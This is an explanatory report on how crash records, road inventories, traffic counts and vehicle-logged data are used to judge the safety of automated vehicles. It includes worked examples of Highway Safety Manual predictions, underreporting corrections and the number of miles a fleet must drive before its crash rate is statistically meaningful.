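# Data for judging the safety of connected and automated vehicles: roadway and crash records compared with continuously collected vehicle data

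## What has to be measured to judge a vehicle's safety, and which kinds of data measure it?

Research on the safety of connected and automated vehicles uses two kinds of data. The older kind consists of crash reports, road inventories, traffic counts and land-use records, which police, highway departments and planning offices have compiled to manage roads and human drivers. The newer kind consists of logs that vehicles record of their own position, speed, braking and surroundings as they drive. Researchers compare the two to find out whether a self-driving car crashes less often, or less severely, than a human driver would in its place.

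"Connected" and "automated" describe separate properties of a vehicle. A connected vehicle sends data to other vehicles, roadside equipment or a company's servers, so an ordinary car with a modem and a human driver can count. An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself. The literature often groups the two as "connected and automated vehicles" (CAVs), but a finding about one property may not hold for the other.

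SAE International, a professional society of vehicle engineers, defines the common six-level scale of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person drives without sustained help, and at Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise it constantly (Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, *From Traditional to Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A person must take over from a Level 3 system when it signals. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over, but it works only under limited conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather. A Level 5 system would work everywhere. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles.

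The automation level describes the feature in use, not the car. A car with a Level 2 feature is a Level 0 car whenever the driver has switched that feature off, so a crash report that gives only the make and model does not show who or what was driving. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because that feature intervenes only for a moment. The scale also assigns roles regardless of what people actually do, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver.

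### Events, severity and exposure

The number of road deaths depends on both how dangerous driving is and how much people drive. According to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report from the American transportation research group TRIP, US vehicle miles travelled fell by 11 percent from 2019 to 2020, as the pandemic began. Deaths still rose from 36,355 to 39,007, and the rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. Three percent more people died on US roads in 2025 than in 2015, but Americans drove 7 percent more miles, so the rate fell from 1.15 to 1.10. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles.

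A safety rate requires events, a severity threshold that decides which events count, and exposure, meaning the amount of driving in which the events could have happened. Comparing an automated fleet with human drivers requires all three for both groups. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, sets out these requirements. They work for Waymo, a driverless-taxi company with an interest in the result, but the requirements follow from simple arithmetic. The paper also points to the Standing General Order, a 2021 US order that requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The reports include events and severity, but the order does not require mileage, so nobody can compute a crash rate from them alone.

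For severity, US police rate each person in a crash on a five-step scale known by its letters, KABCO. Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* gives the definitions from the national guideline for crash reports:

- K, fatal injury: the person dies within 30 days of the crash. Police change an earlier rating if the death comes later than the report.
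- A, suspected serious injury: for example a broken arm or leg, a crush injury, significant burns, paralysis, or unconsciousness on leaving the scene.
- B, suspected minor injury: an injury that is evident at the scene but falls short of A, such as bruises or small cuts.
- C, possible injury: the person limps or complains of pain, say, but has no readily evident wound.
- O, no apparent injury.

A police officer assigns the letter, usually without a medical examination, and the categories are broad enough that A covers both a broken arm and paralysis. Doctors and crash researchers use a separate anatomical scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and NHTSA maintains "translators" that convert police ratings into it to estimate the cost of crashes. However, federal rules require the states to use the same definition of a serious injury, according to the Federal Highway Administration page *The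 National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*.

The choice of severity threshold matters because deaths are hard to miss but so rare that a small fleet may drive for years without one. Minor crashes are common, but many are missing from police records, which generally cover only crashes with an injury or a given amount of property damage. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) describes this limit on police records. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote the framework after Uber's self-driving unit approached it.

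Exposure is usually measured in miles, but the risk per mile varies. In 2024, by TRIP's figures, 28 motorcyclists died per 100 million miles, compared with 0.78 passenger car occupants. Risk also varies by place and hour, which can greatly change the human benchmark, the crash rate with which analysts compare a driverless fleet. Scanlon and colleagues cite work by Chen and others on an automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, its miles shifted to denser districts, and the matching human rate rose to more than 30 percent above that average. A fixed county-wide benchmark would therefore have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

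Software adds a difficulty that human benchmarks do not have. Companies revise their driving systems often, and miles from last year's version may be poor evidence about this year's. Starting the count afresh at each update would leave too few miles to analyse. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest a weighted average instead:

A(n) = W × D(n) + (1 − W) × A(n − 1)

Here D(n) is the safety measure for the latest period, A(n − 1) is the running average up to then, and W is the weight on the latest period. With W at 0.6, the latest month counts for 60 percent, the month before for 24 percent, and the one before that for just under 10 percent. The weight on older months keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. But the formula gives a month the same weight no matter how few miles the fleet drove in it, so a single crash in a low-mileage month could swing the average.

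Even when the counts for human drivers and automated vehicles are both accurate, a comparison can mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Suppose human drivers in a city cover 10 million miles and have 20 two-car crashes. That is 2 crashes per million miles but 4 crashed vehicles per million miles. If an automated fleet drives 1 million miles and 3 of its cars are in crashes, its rate is 3 crashed vehicles per million miles. That is 50 percent higher than the human crash rate, but 25 percent lower than the human crashed-vehicle rate, which is the like-for-like comparison. Scanlon and colleagues found this mismatch in several published comparisons that used ready-made national statistics. Analysts can correct it by counting vehicles in the raw crash files.

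### Conventional and new sources

Khattak, Mahdinia and colleagues (2019), in their University of Tennessee report *Big Data Generated by Connected and Automated Vehicles for Safety Monitoring*, divided the sources of safety data into conventional and new. Conventional sources include roadway parameters, roadside elements, land use and planning data. Devices collect most of the new data automatically and continuously, in volumes that need a great deal of storage. Connected and automated vehicles are among the most important new sources because they supply trajectory data (time-stamped positions and speeds) and component-status data (signals on the state of parts and software, such as the brakes, the wipers or the automation).

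The boundary between conventional data and newer vehicle data is blurred. A fuller list in the same report also counts loop detectors, video, GPS, Bluetooth devices, social media and weather as conventional sources. Yet a loop detector, a wire coil in the road surface that registers passing vehicles, works automatically and continuously, and most connected vehicles get their trajectories from GPS. Neither list mentions police crash reports, although "crash" was the most frequent keyword in the literature that Khattak and colleagues analysed, with 2,474 occurrences. Sorting data by who compiles them and how is clearer. Conventional roadway records are then those that public agencies compile periodically, including crash reports, and the newer data are those that vehicles record as they drive. Some sources, such as company crash reports and instrumented-car studies, still belong partly to both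 groups.

| Data | Who collects it | How often | What one record looks like | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police crash reports | Police; state agencies compile them | Once per crash that police record | A form with time, place, vehicles and a KABCO letter for each person | Events and severity |
| Road inventories and traffic counts | Highway agencies | Periodic surveys and yearly estimates | A stretch of road with its lanes, speed limit and average daily traffic | Exposure |
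| Land-use and planning data | Planning agencies | Every few years | A zone and its uses, or a household and its trips | Background to exposure |
| Company crash reports under the Standing General Order | Vehicle makers and operators | Once per qualifying crash | A form with standard fields on the crash and the automation | Events and severity, without exposure |
| Trajectory data | Vehicles, phones, company servers | Continuously, often several times a second | Vehicle, time, position, speed | Exposure; risky motion |
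| Component-status data | The vehicle's own computers | Continuously, or at each change of state | Time, component, state (for example "automation engaged") | System failures; who or what was driving |
| Camera, radar and lidar data | Mainly automated vehicles | Continuously while driving | An image, or a cloud of measured points | Detail on events and on how hard an impact was |
| Naturalistic driving studies | Researchers, in volunteers' cars | Continuously for the length of the study | A trip with speed, acceleration, driver's gaze and surroundings | All three quantities, for a small sample |

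No single data source in the table covers events, severity and exposure for a whole population of drivers, so benchmarks for human drivers combine sources. For example, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, combined police-reported crashes with public mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to get separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets. Other researchers have built benchmarks from telematics, dash cameras, insurance claims and professional fleets.

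Khattak and colleagues reviewed up to 100 papers, theses and reports on the safety of connected and automated vehicles and classified how they generated data. They counted 43 sources on physical systems, such as vehicles, radio links and traffic management centres, and 48 on methods, such as simulation, mapping and data fusion. They found none on institutions, meaning organisational structures, incentives and initiatives, and called this a clear gap. Their search terms included "connected vehicles", "big data" and "crash", which would find work by engineers more readily than work by lawyers or economists, so the count of zero probably exaggerates the gap. Still, the missing mileage in the Standing General Order is an institutional matter, because vehicles log every mile they drive but the order does not require companies to report the total.

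A large amount of vehicle data does not necessarily provide much evidence about safety. Masello and colleagues reviewed 103 vehicle datasets. Thirty-five came from naturalistic driving, in which instruments record people driving as usual. The other 68 served to train self-driving software to do things like spot pedestrians or follow lanes, and many of these came from cars with a human at the wheel. The reviewers found a lack of public data on how drivers deal with partial automation, where a person and a system share the work, or how they respond when the system hands back control.

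### Crashes and what comes before them

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues separate lagging measures, which record actual harm, from leading measures, which record behaviour that tends to precede it. Lagging measures include crashes, injuries, deaths and repair costs. Leading measures include traffic violations and surrogate safety measures, which are signs of risky motion such as near-misses and hard braking. Leading measures are useful because they record more frequent events. A car may brake hard many times for every crash it has, so a fleet can collect a usable sample of hard braking long before it has enough crashes to give a reliable crash rate.

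Both conventional records and new vehicle data can contain leading and lagging measures. Conventional records include traffic tickets, which are a leading measure, while the new data include lagging measures such as an automated car's sensor log of its own collision.

The value of a leading measure depends on its link to harm, and for automated vehicles that link is partly assumed. Human drivers with more violations go on to have more crashes, and the link is strongest for failures to yield and ignored signals. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that this relationship may not hold for software. Breaking a rule can also be the safe choice, as when a car crosses an unbroken line to avoid a collision.

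Disengagements have worse problems as a safety measure. A disengagement happens when the automation switches off, or a test driver takes over, because of a failure or a danger. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, but the number depends on how cautious the test drivers are, and a company can lower it by encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is less safe. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider disengagements a poor measure while a system is still in development. They also class them as impossible to compare between people and machines, since human driving has no equivalent. Analysts can compare police-reported crashes per mile, they write, and could compare near-misses and unreported minor crashes if someone collected the human data. Since 2018 that data has begun to be collected, because telematics and dash cameras now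 record human driving too.

Component-status data supports another kind of leading measure, failures inside the vehicle that have not yet affected anything outside it. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes safety performance indicators, which developers attach to the claims in a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to operate. For example, if the argument assumes a maximum rate of sensor dropouts, the indicator counts the dropouts and shows when they exceed that rate. Zoox, a driverless-taxi company, has a "robot monitor" that assesses the overall health of the vehicle's hardware and software.

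The British research laboratory TRL argues in *In use monitoring of AVs* that a regulator should combine leading and lagging indicators, since one measure from traffic statistics is not enough. How far an outsider can do this depends on access to the vehicle's data. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) explains that an SAE document, J3237, sorts driving metrics by the data they need. Anyone can compute a "black box" metric without data from the driving system, while a "grey box" metric needs the system's status signals and a "white box" metric needs its full internal data. For example, a roadside camera is enough to measure the gap between two cars, but an investigator needs the company's logs to learn whether the automated car had detected the other one.

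## What do crash reports, road inventories and traffic counts contain, and how do engineers use them?

Most US crash statistics begin with a form that a police officer fills in at the scene or soon afterwards. The officer notes the time, place, weather, type of collision, and the vehicles and people involved, and usually adds a diagram and a short written account. A state agency then enters the form into a database. Highway departments keep separate files on the roads and their traffic. Engineers link the crash records to these files by route and milepost, or by coordinates, to find out how many crashes a stretch of road has had relative to its traffic.

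| US source | What one record covers | Typical fields |
|---|---|---|
| State crash files | A crash that police reported, linked to its vehicles and people | Time, place, light, weather, collision type; make, model and identification number; age, seat, belt use, KABCO letter |
| Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) | A crash with a death within 30 days | Similar fields in one national coding, plus alcohol tests, driving record and time of death |
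| Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) | One police report from a national sample | Police fields in national coding, plus a statistical weight |
| Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) | One sampled crash with a towed passenger vehicle | Police fields, plus medical descriptions of injuries |
| State road inventories | A road segment, intersection or ramp | Length, lanes, widths, shoulders, curves, traffic control, daily traffic |
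| Highway Safety Information System (HSIS) | Crash, road and traffic files from selected states | Matching location codes that let researchers join the files |
| Highway Performance Monitoring System (HPMS) | A section of highway in one year | Class of road, length, lanes, average daily traffic |
| Highway Statistics table HM-71 | An urbanized area in one year | Road miles and daily vehicle miles for each class of road |

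### Crash files

A state crash file contains every crash for which police filed a report, but states differ in what they collect and how they define it. Thirty-four states send their files to NHTSA, according to its study of crash costs, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Outside researchers need a state's permission to use NHTSA's copy. Some states publish their files themselves. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), for example, downloaded ten years of crash records from public websites in California and Virginia for *From Lagging to Leading*.

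The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which the federal government started in 1975, is a census, so it should contain every fatal crash on a public road. Analysts in each state combine police reports with death certificates, toxicology results, and licence and registration files, and code them all in the same way. FARS recorded 39,254 deaths in 2024, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs FARS, counts only crashes that began, or did harm, on a public road. It leaves out private property that the public does not regularly use for transport, including some driveways and parts of parking lots. This matters for driverless taxis because they often pick up and drop off passengers in such places.

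NHTSA samples non-fatal crashes because a national census of them would be much larger. Until 2015, its General Estimates System drew about 50,000 police reports a year from some 400 police jurisdictions in 60 areas. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) replaced it in 2016 with a better sample design. Each sampled report has a weight equal to the number of crashes it represents. Police reported about 6.6 million crashes in 2019, so the average weight in a sample of 50,000 would be about 130. The weights make national totals possible but make the system a poor guide to any one city.

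Counts from before and after the change of system are also not directly comparable. The old sample counted 10 to 15 percent fewer crashes or injuries than state files did, while Blincoe and colleagues found that the new system, CRSS, came within half a percent of the total from state transportation departments. Much of the rise in the raw number of injuries, from 2.25 million in 2010 to 2.74 million in 2019, therefore came from better counting. The spike in 2016 was a start-up error in the new system.

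CISS is smaller and more detailed. It samples crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and it uses medical records to code injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. NHTSA used CISS data to develop its newest translators, which convert the letter codes police use for injury severity to that scale.

British police record crashes in a national system, STATS19, which has one common set of fields but covers only crashes in which someone was hurt. Researchers therefore have no British police count of minor property-damage crashes to compare with an automated fleet's minor collisions. In Germany, the GIDAS project sends investigators to a sample of injury crashes, mainly around Hanover and Dresden, to measure the scene and reconstruct the collision. GIDAS is closer in purpose to CISS than to a state crash file.

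### Road inventories and mileage

A road inventory is a list of segments and intersections with their physical features. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the Model Inventory of Roadway Elements (MIRE), a list of about 200 items that includes lane width, shoulder type, curve radius and the type of traffic control at an intersection. Federal rules require only a core set of these items, which states should have for all public roads by 30 September 2026. Busy highways generally have the fullest records, while data on local streets may be limited to length, surface and a rough estimate of traffic. Researchers who need crash, road and traffic files together often use the Highway Safety Information System (HSIS), for which FHWA gathers and cleans data from a small group of states, including Washington, Minnesota and Ohio.

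Nobody measures the total distance that Americans drive. States estimate it by counting vehicles at sampled places. Permanent counters, many of them loop detectors, run all year at a limited number of sites. Elsewhere, crews put out portable counters, typically for 48 hours, and return to a site every few years. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Average the short count to get vehicles per day. If a counter records 20,600 vehicles over a Tuesday and Wednesday in July, the average is 10,300.
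2. Correct for the day and season, using the permanent counters on similar roads. If those roads carry 3 percent more traffic on July weekdays than on an average day, divide by 1.03. The result, 10,000, is the annual average daily traffic (AADT).
3. Multiply by the length of the section and the days in the year. One mile at 10,000 vehicles a day gives 3.65 million vehicle miles a year.
4. Add up the sections, and scale up any sample to represent the whole class of road.

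In years without a count, the state applies a growth factor to the most recent count. For most local streets, it reports only an overall estimate, using a method it chooses. States send the results to HPMS each year, and FHWA publishes summaries in its Highway Statistics series. The national death rates in the previous section are therefore a nearly complete count of deaths divided by an estimate of miles driven.

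Table HM-71 is especially useful for studies of driverless taxis because it gives mileage by urbanized area and class of road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used it to compute crash rates for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated. The study could exclude interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet run. It could not separate day from night or cars from trucks, because the table does not. Passenger vehicles account for more than 90 percent of urban miles, so the mix of vehicle types probably matters little. The lack of data on time of day is a more serious limitation, because a taxi fleet may drive at very different times from commuters.

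### From records to an expected number of crashes

Engineers use these files mainly to decide which roads to fix. The standard US method is in the *Highway Safety Manual*, which AASHTO, the association of state highway and transportation officials, published in 2010. AASHTO added a supplement on freeways in 2014. The manual's part on country roads goes back at least to FHWA's *Prediction of the Expected Safety Performance of Rural Two-Lane Highways* (2000), which set out an algorithm for predicting safety from features such as lane width, curves, grades and driveways.

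The manual's method combines a road's own crash record with the average for similar roads, because a raw crash count is a poor guide to how dangerous a road is. A mile of road may have five crashes one year and one the next without any change to the road. Statisticians call this tendency for extreme counts to be followed by more typical ones regression to the mean. If engineers treat the roads with the worst recent records, many of those roads will have fewer crashes the next year anyway, and the treatment will appear to have worked.

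The manual's chapter *Predictive Method for Rural Two-Lane Two-Way Roads* divides a road into intersections and uniform segments and predicts crashes for each. The general form is:

N(predicted) = N(spf) × (CMF₁ × CMF₂ × …) × C

N(spf) comes from a safety performance function, an equation fitted to crashes on many similar roads. For a rural two-lane segment of length L miles, the 2010 manual uses:

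N(spf) = AADT × L × 365 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.312)

The first four terms give the exposure in millions of vehicle miles, and e^(−0.312), or about 0.732, is the number of crashes per million vehicle miles. With 10,000 vehicles a day over one mile, the function gives 3.65 × 0.732 = 2.67 crashes a year. Intersection crashes require separate functions.

That number applies to a road with standard features, called "base conditions", which include 12-foot lanes, 6-foot paved shoulders, five driveways per mile, and no curves, grades or lighting. Crash modification factors (CMFs) adjust the number for roads that differ from these conditions. A CMF of 1.10 means that a feature is associated with 10 percent more crashes than the base condition, and it raises the prediction to 2.94. The chapter has twelve CMFs for segments.

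C adjusts for local conditions, such as weather, drivers, animals and reporting habits. For example, the National Academies' *Models for Two-Lane Rural Highways* describes models fitted to Washington State roads and tested in Ohio. The models predicted 630 crashes on the Ohio segments, but 850 had occurred, so Ohio would need a factor of about 1.35. Their prediction for injury crashes was much closer, at 208 compared with an actual count of 195. The Ohio roads had narrower shoulders on average, which may explain some of the gap in total crashes. The worked example here uses C = 1.

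The last step, the empirical Bayes correction, brings in what happened on the road itself:

N(expected) = w × N(predicted) + (1 − w) × N(observed)

w = 1 / (1 + k × N(predicted))

The overdispersion parameter, k, measures how much crash counts vary, beyond chance, among roads with the same recorded features. If they varied only by chance, k would be zero and w would be 1, so the road's own record would not affect the estimate. The larger k is, the more weight the record gets. For these segments, k is 0.236 divided by the length in miles. If the example road had 5 crashes in the year, then w = 1 / (1 + 0.236 × 2.94) = 0.59, and the estimate is 0.59 × 2.94 + 0.41 × 5 = 3.8 crashes a year, which is above the 2.94 predicted for roads of its type but below the 5 recorded.

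One year of crash data is limited evidence, and the manual recommends at least two. When the data cover several years, the predicted and observed numbers are totals for the whole period. If the same road had 25 crashes in five years, the prediction would be 14.7 crashes, w would fall to 0.22, and the estimate would be about 4.5 crashes a year. The observed average would still be 5 a year, but it would have more weight in the estimate.

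A second edition will change the equation for this kind of road. AASHTO expected to publish it in 2025, but it was apparently still unpublished in mid-2026. FHWA's *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study* (2026) records that AASHTO had allowed a contractor to use a "working draft" between April and June. According to the National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025), the draft keeps the empirical Bayes step, renames the factors inside the predictive method "adjustment factors", and has new functions for all crashes and for injury crashes on rural two-lane roads.

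The research behind the new functions gives this equation for all crashes on a segment:

N(spf) = e^(−7.463) × AADT^0.927 × L

For the example road it gives 2.93 crashes a year instead of 2.67. Doubling the traffic now raises the prediction by 90 percent rather than 100. The new research also implies a smaller k, about 0.135 for a mile of road, which raises the weight on the model from 0.59 to 0.70. With the same factor of 1.10 and 5 crashes, the corrected estimate is still 3.8. The final manual may differ slightly, because its developers recalibrated many of the new functions to data from a single state.

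The factors are statistical associations, and some have proved implausible. The equations in the first edition's freeway chapter associated shoulder rumble strips, the grooves that warn drifting drivers, with more fatal and serious crashes, contrary to other evidence. The second edition's developers removed the factor from the freeway method while FHWA investigated.

The manual's equations average over everyone who drove on the road when the crashes happened and include no information about the vehicles. They can therefore estimate how risky a street is for ordinary traffic, but not whether a particular fleet handles it well. Li and colleagues keep the manual's statistical approach but add the rate of hard braking on each segment, measured from vehicles.

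### What the records do well and where they fail

Conventional records document actual harm and cover every make of car and every kind of driver, and FARS data go back half a century. Much of the data is public, so outsiders can repeat an analysis without asking a company for access.

The data arrive slowly, though. NHTSA's estimate of road deaths from January to June 2026 was still preliminary when Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reported it on 1 December, five months after the period ended. Detailed files take longer. The study Teoh and colleagues published in July 2026 included crashes only up to December 2024, so it missed the following year, when Waymo's mileage grew rapidly. By the time such a study is published, a fleet may have replaced the software it covers several times.

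Serious crashes are also rare on any one road. The new research equations for rural two-lane roads predict about one injury crash a year and one fatal or serious-injury crash every six years on the example mile, which carries 10,000 vehicles a day. An engineer relying on severe crashes alone could wait a decade to learn whether a change had helped. Local streets have even fewer crashes. The California sample that Li and colleagues used had about 202,000 crashes on 48,000 local segments in ten years, or roughly 0.4 per segment per year.

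Location data can also be poor. Teoh and colleagues found that coordinates were often missing from California's crash file, so they matched the names of cities and regions to maps instead. Where the road type was missing, they inferred it from the road's name, treating roads whose names began with "I-" as likely freeways. This matching works reasonably well for a whole metropolitan area, but it would not identify the junction where a crash happened.

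States also differ in which crashes they require to be reported. Blincoe and colleagues list property-damage thresholds of $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania's criterion is whether a vehicle needs towing, and some states, such as Colorado, have no threshold. A crash causing $600 in damage could therefore enter police records in Phoenix but fall below the threshold in San Francisco. Police may also decline to write a report after a driver calls them.

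The letters police use to rate injury severity are sometimes wrong. Blincoe and colleagues compared police ratings with medical ones for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. About 26 percent of the people police rated as uninjured were injured. Among those rated "A", the most serious rating short of death, 32 percent had only a minor injury. These cases date from the 1980s because newer crash investigations do not cover these road users, though the researchers could use recent data for vehicle occupants.

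### Crashes that never reach a police file

Underreporting is the largest gap for anyone comparing people with machines. Blincoe and colleagues estimated it for 2019:

| Type of crash | Reported by police | Not in police records | Unreported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |
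| All | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 53.2% |

Police records missed about 34 percent of people with minor injuries and 27 percent of those with moderate injuries, but only 6 percent of those with serious injuries. A 2026 report from the National Academies cites studies in which reporting was lowest for injuries to motorcyclists and cyclists.

These percentages rest on old, indirect evidence, so they are less precise than they look. In late 2009 and early 2010, a survey commissioned by NHTSA interviewed about 2,300 households that had been through a crash. About 36 percent of the vehicles damaged in crashes without injury had not been reported to police, according to the survey. Insurance records contained far more claims than the survey implied, and NHTSA's analysts, who trusted those records more, estimated that the share was about 60 percent. The estimate for the most common crashes therefore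 depends heavily on which source one trusts.

The injury figure has a different weakness, because the survey collected details only about the injuries of the person on the phone. Blincoe and colleagues used answers about other injured people in the car to scale up the unreported rate by a factor of 1.51, and assumed that those people had the same mix of injuries as the people surveyed. They then applied the old rates to 2019 crashes, so the estimate would not reflect any change in drivers' habits since the survey.

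If an automated fleet logs every contact while human drivers appear only in police records, analysts have to multiply the human count by about 2.5 for property-damage crashes and 1.5 for injury crashes to make the two comparable. Without that correction, human drivers look safer than they are. Analysts who build human benchmarks either apply such a correction or compare only crashes severe enough that police seldom miss them.

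### Who or what was driving

A police report seldom shows whether automation was engaged. The officer usually arrives after the crash, and the damage looks much the same whether the car or a person was steering. Drivers may not know which feature was on, and some have a reason to blame the car or hide that they were relying on it. A system may also switch off just before impact. The best evidence is in the vehicle's memory or on the manufacturer's servers, which officers rarely check after a minor crash.

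Driverless taxis are easier to recognise, because the driver's seat is empty and the company's name is often on the side. But a car with the company's name on it may not be driving itself, since employees sometimes drive these cars by hand. Teoh and colleagues reviewed 977 incidents that companies had reported to regulators for highly automated vehicles, and found that the automation was not engaged in 107 of them.

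To improve crash report forms, NHTSA and state safety officials developed the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), a list of fields and definitions for state police reports. The fifth edition, published in 2017, added an entry for whether the vehicle had an automated system, which SAE levels it had, and which level was engaged at the time of the crash. States choose whether and when to adopt the fields, and changing a form means retraining officers and rebuilding databases. Officers who fill in these fields also have to know that a feature may be only Level 2 even if its brand name suggests more automation. Analysts who count "unknown" or blank answers as human driving will understate how often automation was involved.

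The vehicle identification number, which most police reports include, can help show what equipment a vehicle has. Its 17 characters encode the manufacturer, vehicle type, model year, factory and a serial number, and a decoder can often add the trim level and standard features. The number does not reliably show whether the buyer paid for an optional package, and it does not change when a later software update adds a feature. When Waymo fits its own sensors and computers to a Jaguar, the car keeps the number that Jaguar gave it. The number also cannot show whether a system was on at the time of a crash.

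Carmakers know which equipment each car left the factory with. Through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which joins carmakers with NHTSA, they send equipment lists for individual vehicles to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that acts as a neutral third party. MITRE matches the lists to the states' police crash records by vehicle identification number, without letting any carmaker see a rival's data.

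PARTS can estimate a feature's effect without knowing how far each car travelled. It compares crashes that the feature should prevent with control crashes that it should hardly affect, a technique called quasi-induced exposure. Automatic emergency braking should prevent crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead. The control crashes are those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, which happen roughly in proportion to how much the car is on the road. Suppose cars without the feature hit the vehicle ahead 200 times and are hit from behind 200 times, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and are hit from behind 200 times. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, which suggests that the feature halved the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead. The estimate can be wrong if sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, or if people who buy the feature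 drive more carefully.

PARTS reported in January 2025 that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9 percent. These estimates required carmakers' equipment data as well as police records.

The same approach works less well for Level 2 driver assistance. Automatic emergency braking is normally on whenever the car is moving, so knowing that a car has it is nearly the same as knowing it was active. Drivers use Level 2 systems only part of the time, so matching equipment to crashes would show how cars with the system fare overall, including the miles driven with it off. To estimate the system's effect while in use, an analyst would need its status just before each crash and the miles driven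 with it engaged. Police forms and equipment lists don't contain this information.

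## How many miles must be driven before crash counts are informative?

A company that logs every mile and collision can calculate a crash rate from its first week of driving, but early rates depend mostly on chance. A fleet with no crashes in 100,000 miles may be very safe or just lucky. Analysts usually estimate how many miles it takes to tell the difference by treating crashes as a Poisson process, a standard model for counts of rare events.

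### The rule of three

The model assumes that crashes happen at a constant average rate per mile, written λ, and that one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. Over n miles the expected number of crashes is λn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

With k = 0, this reduces to e^(−λn). Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, and someone objects that it is really no safer than the human benchmark. If the objection were right, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−λn), with the human rate as λ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the objection fails once that chance drops to 5 percent:

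e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3 / λ

Under the rule of three, a fleet must drive the distance in which human drivers would average three crashes without having any. This would show with 95 percent confidence that its crash rate is no higher than theirs. For 99 percent confidence, the three becomes 4.6. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman applies the rule to fatal crashes and calculates that a fleet needs about 300 million miles without one to show that it averages at least 100 million miles between them.

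At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 272 million miles. It rises as human driving gets safer, reaching 294 million miles at the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. It also varies by state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) lists rates of 1.50 for Arizona and 0.57 for Massachusetts, which give 200 million and 526 million miles. These rates count deaths, not crashed vehicles, so a like-for-like benchmark would probably be higher and the required distance somewhat shorter.

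More common outcomes require far fewer miles. Waymo's published human benchmark for the cities where it operates is 1.61 crashed vehicles per million miles for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys. By the rule of three, 1.9 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

### RAND's calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove their cars safe by test-driving them. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time. It had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock answered three statistical questions for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, using US rates from 2013.

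| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if the fleet has no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

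The first row uses the rule of three. The second row is much larger because a precise estimate requires many events. The random spread in a count is roughly its square root, so the relative error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. Reducing that error to 20 percent requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and at the human death rate a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

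The third row adds statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an improvement that exists. If a fleet's death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, 5 billion miles of driving would give a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5 percent improvement with the same 80 percent chance takes 215 billion miles.

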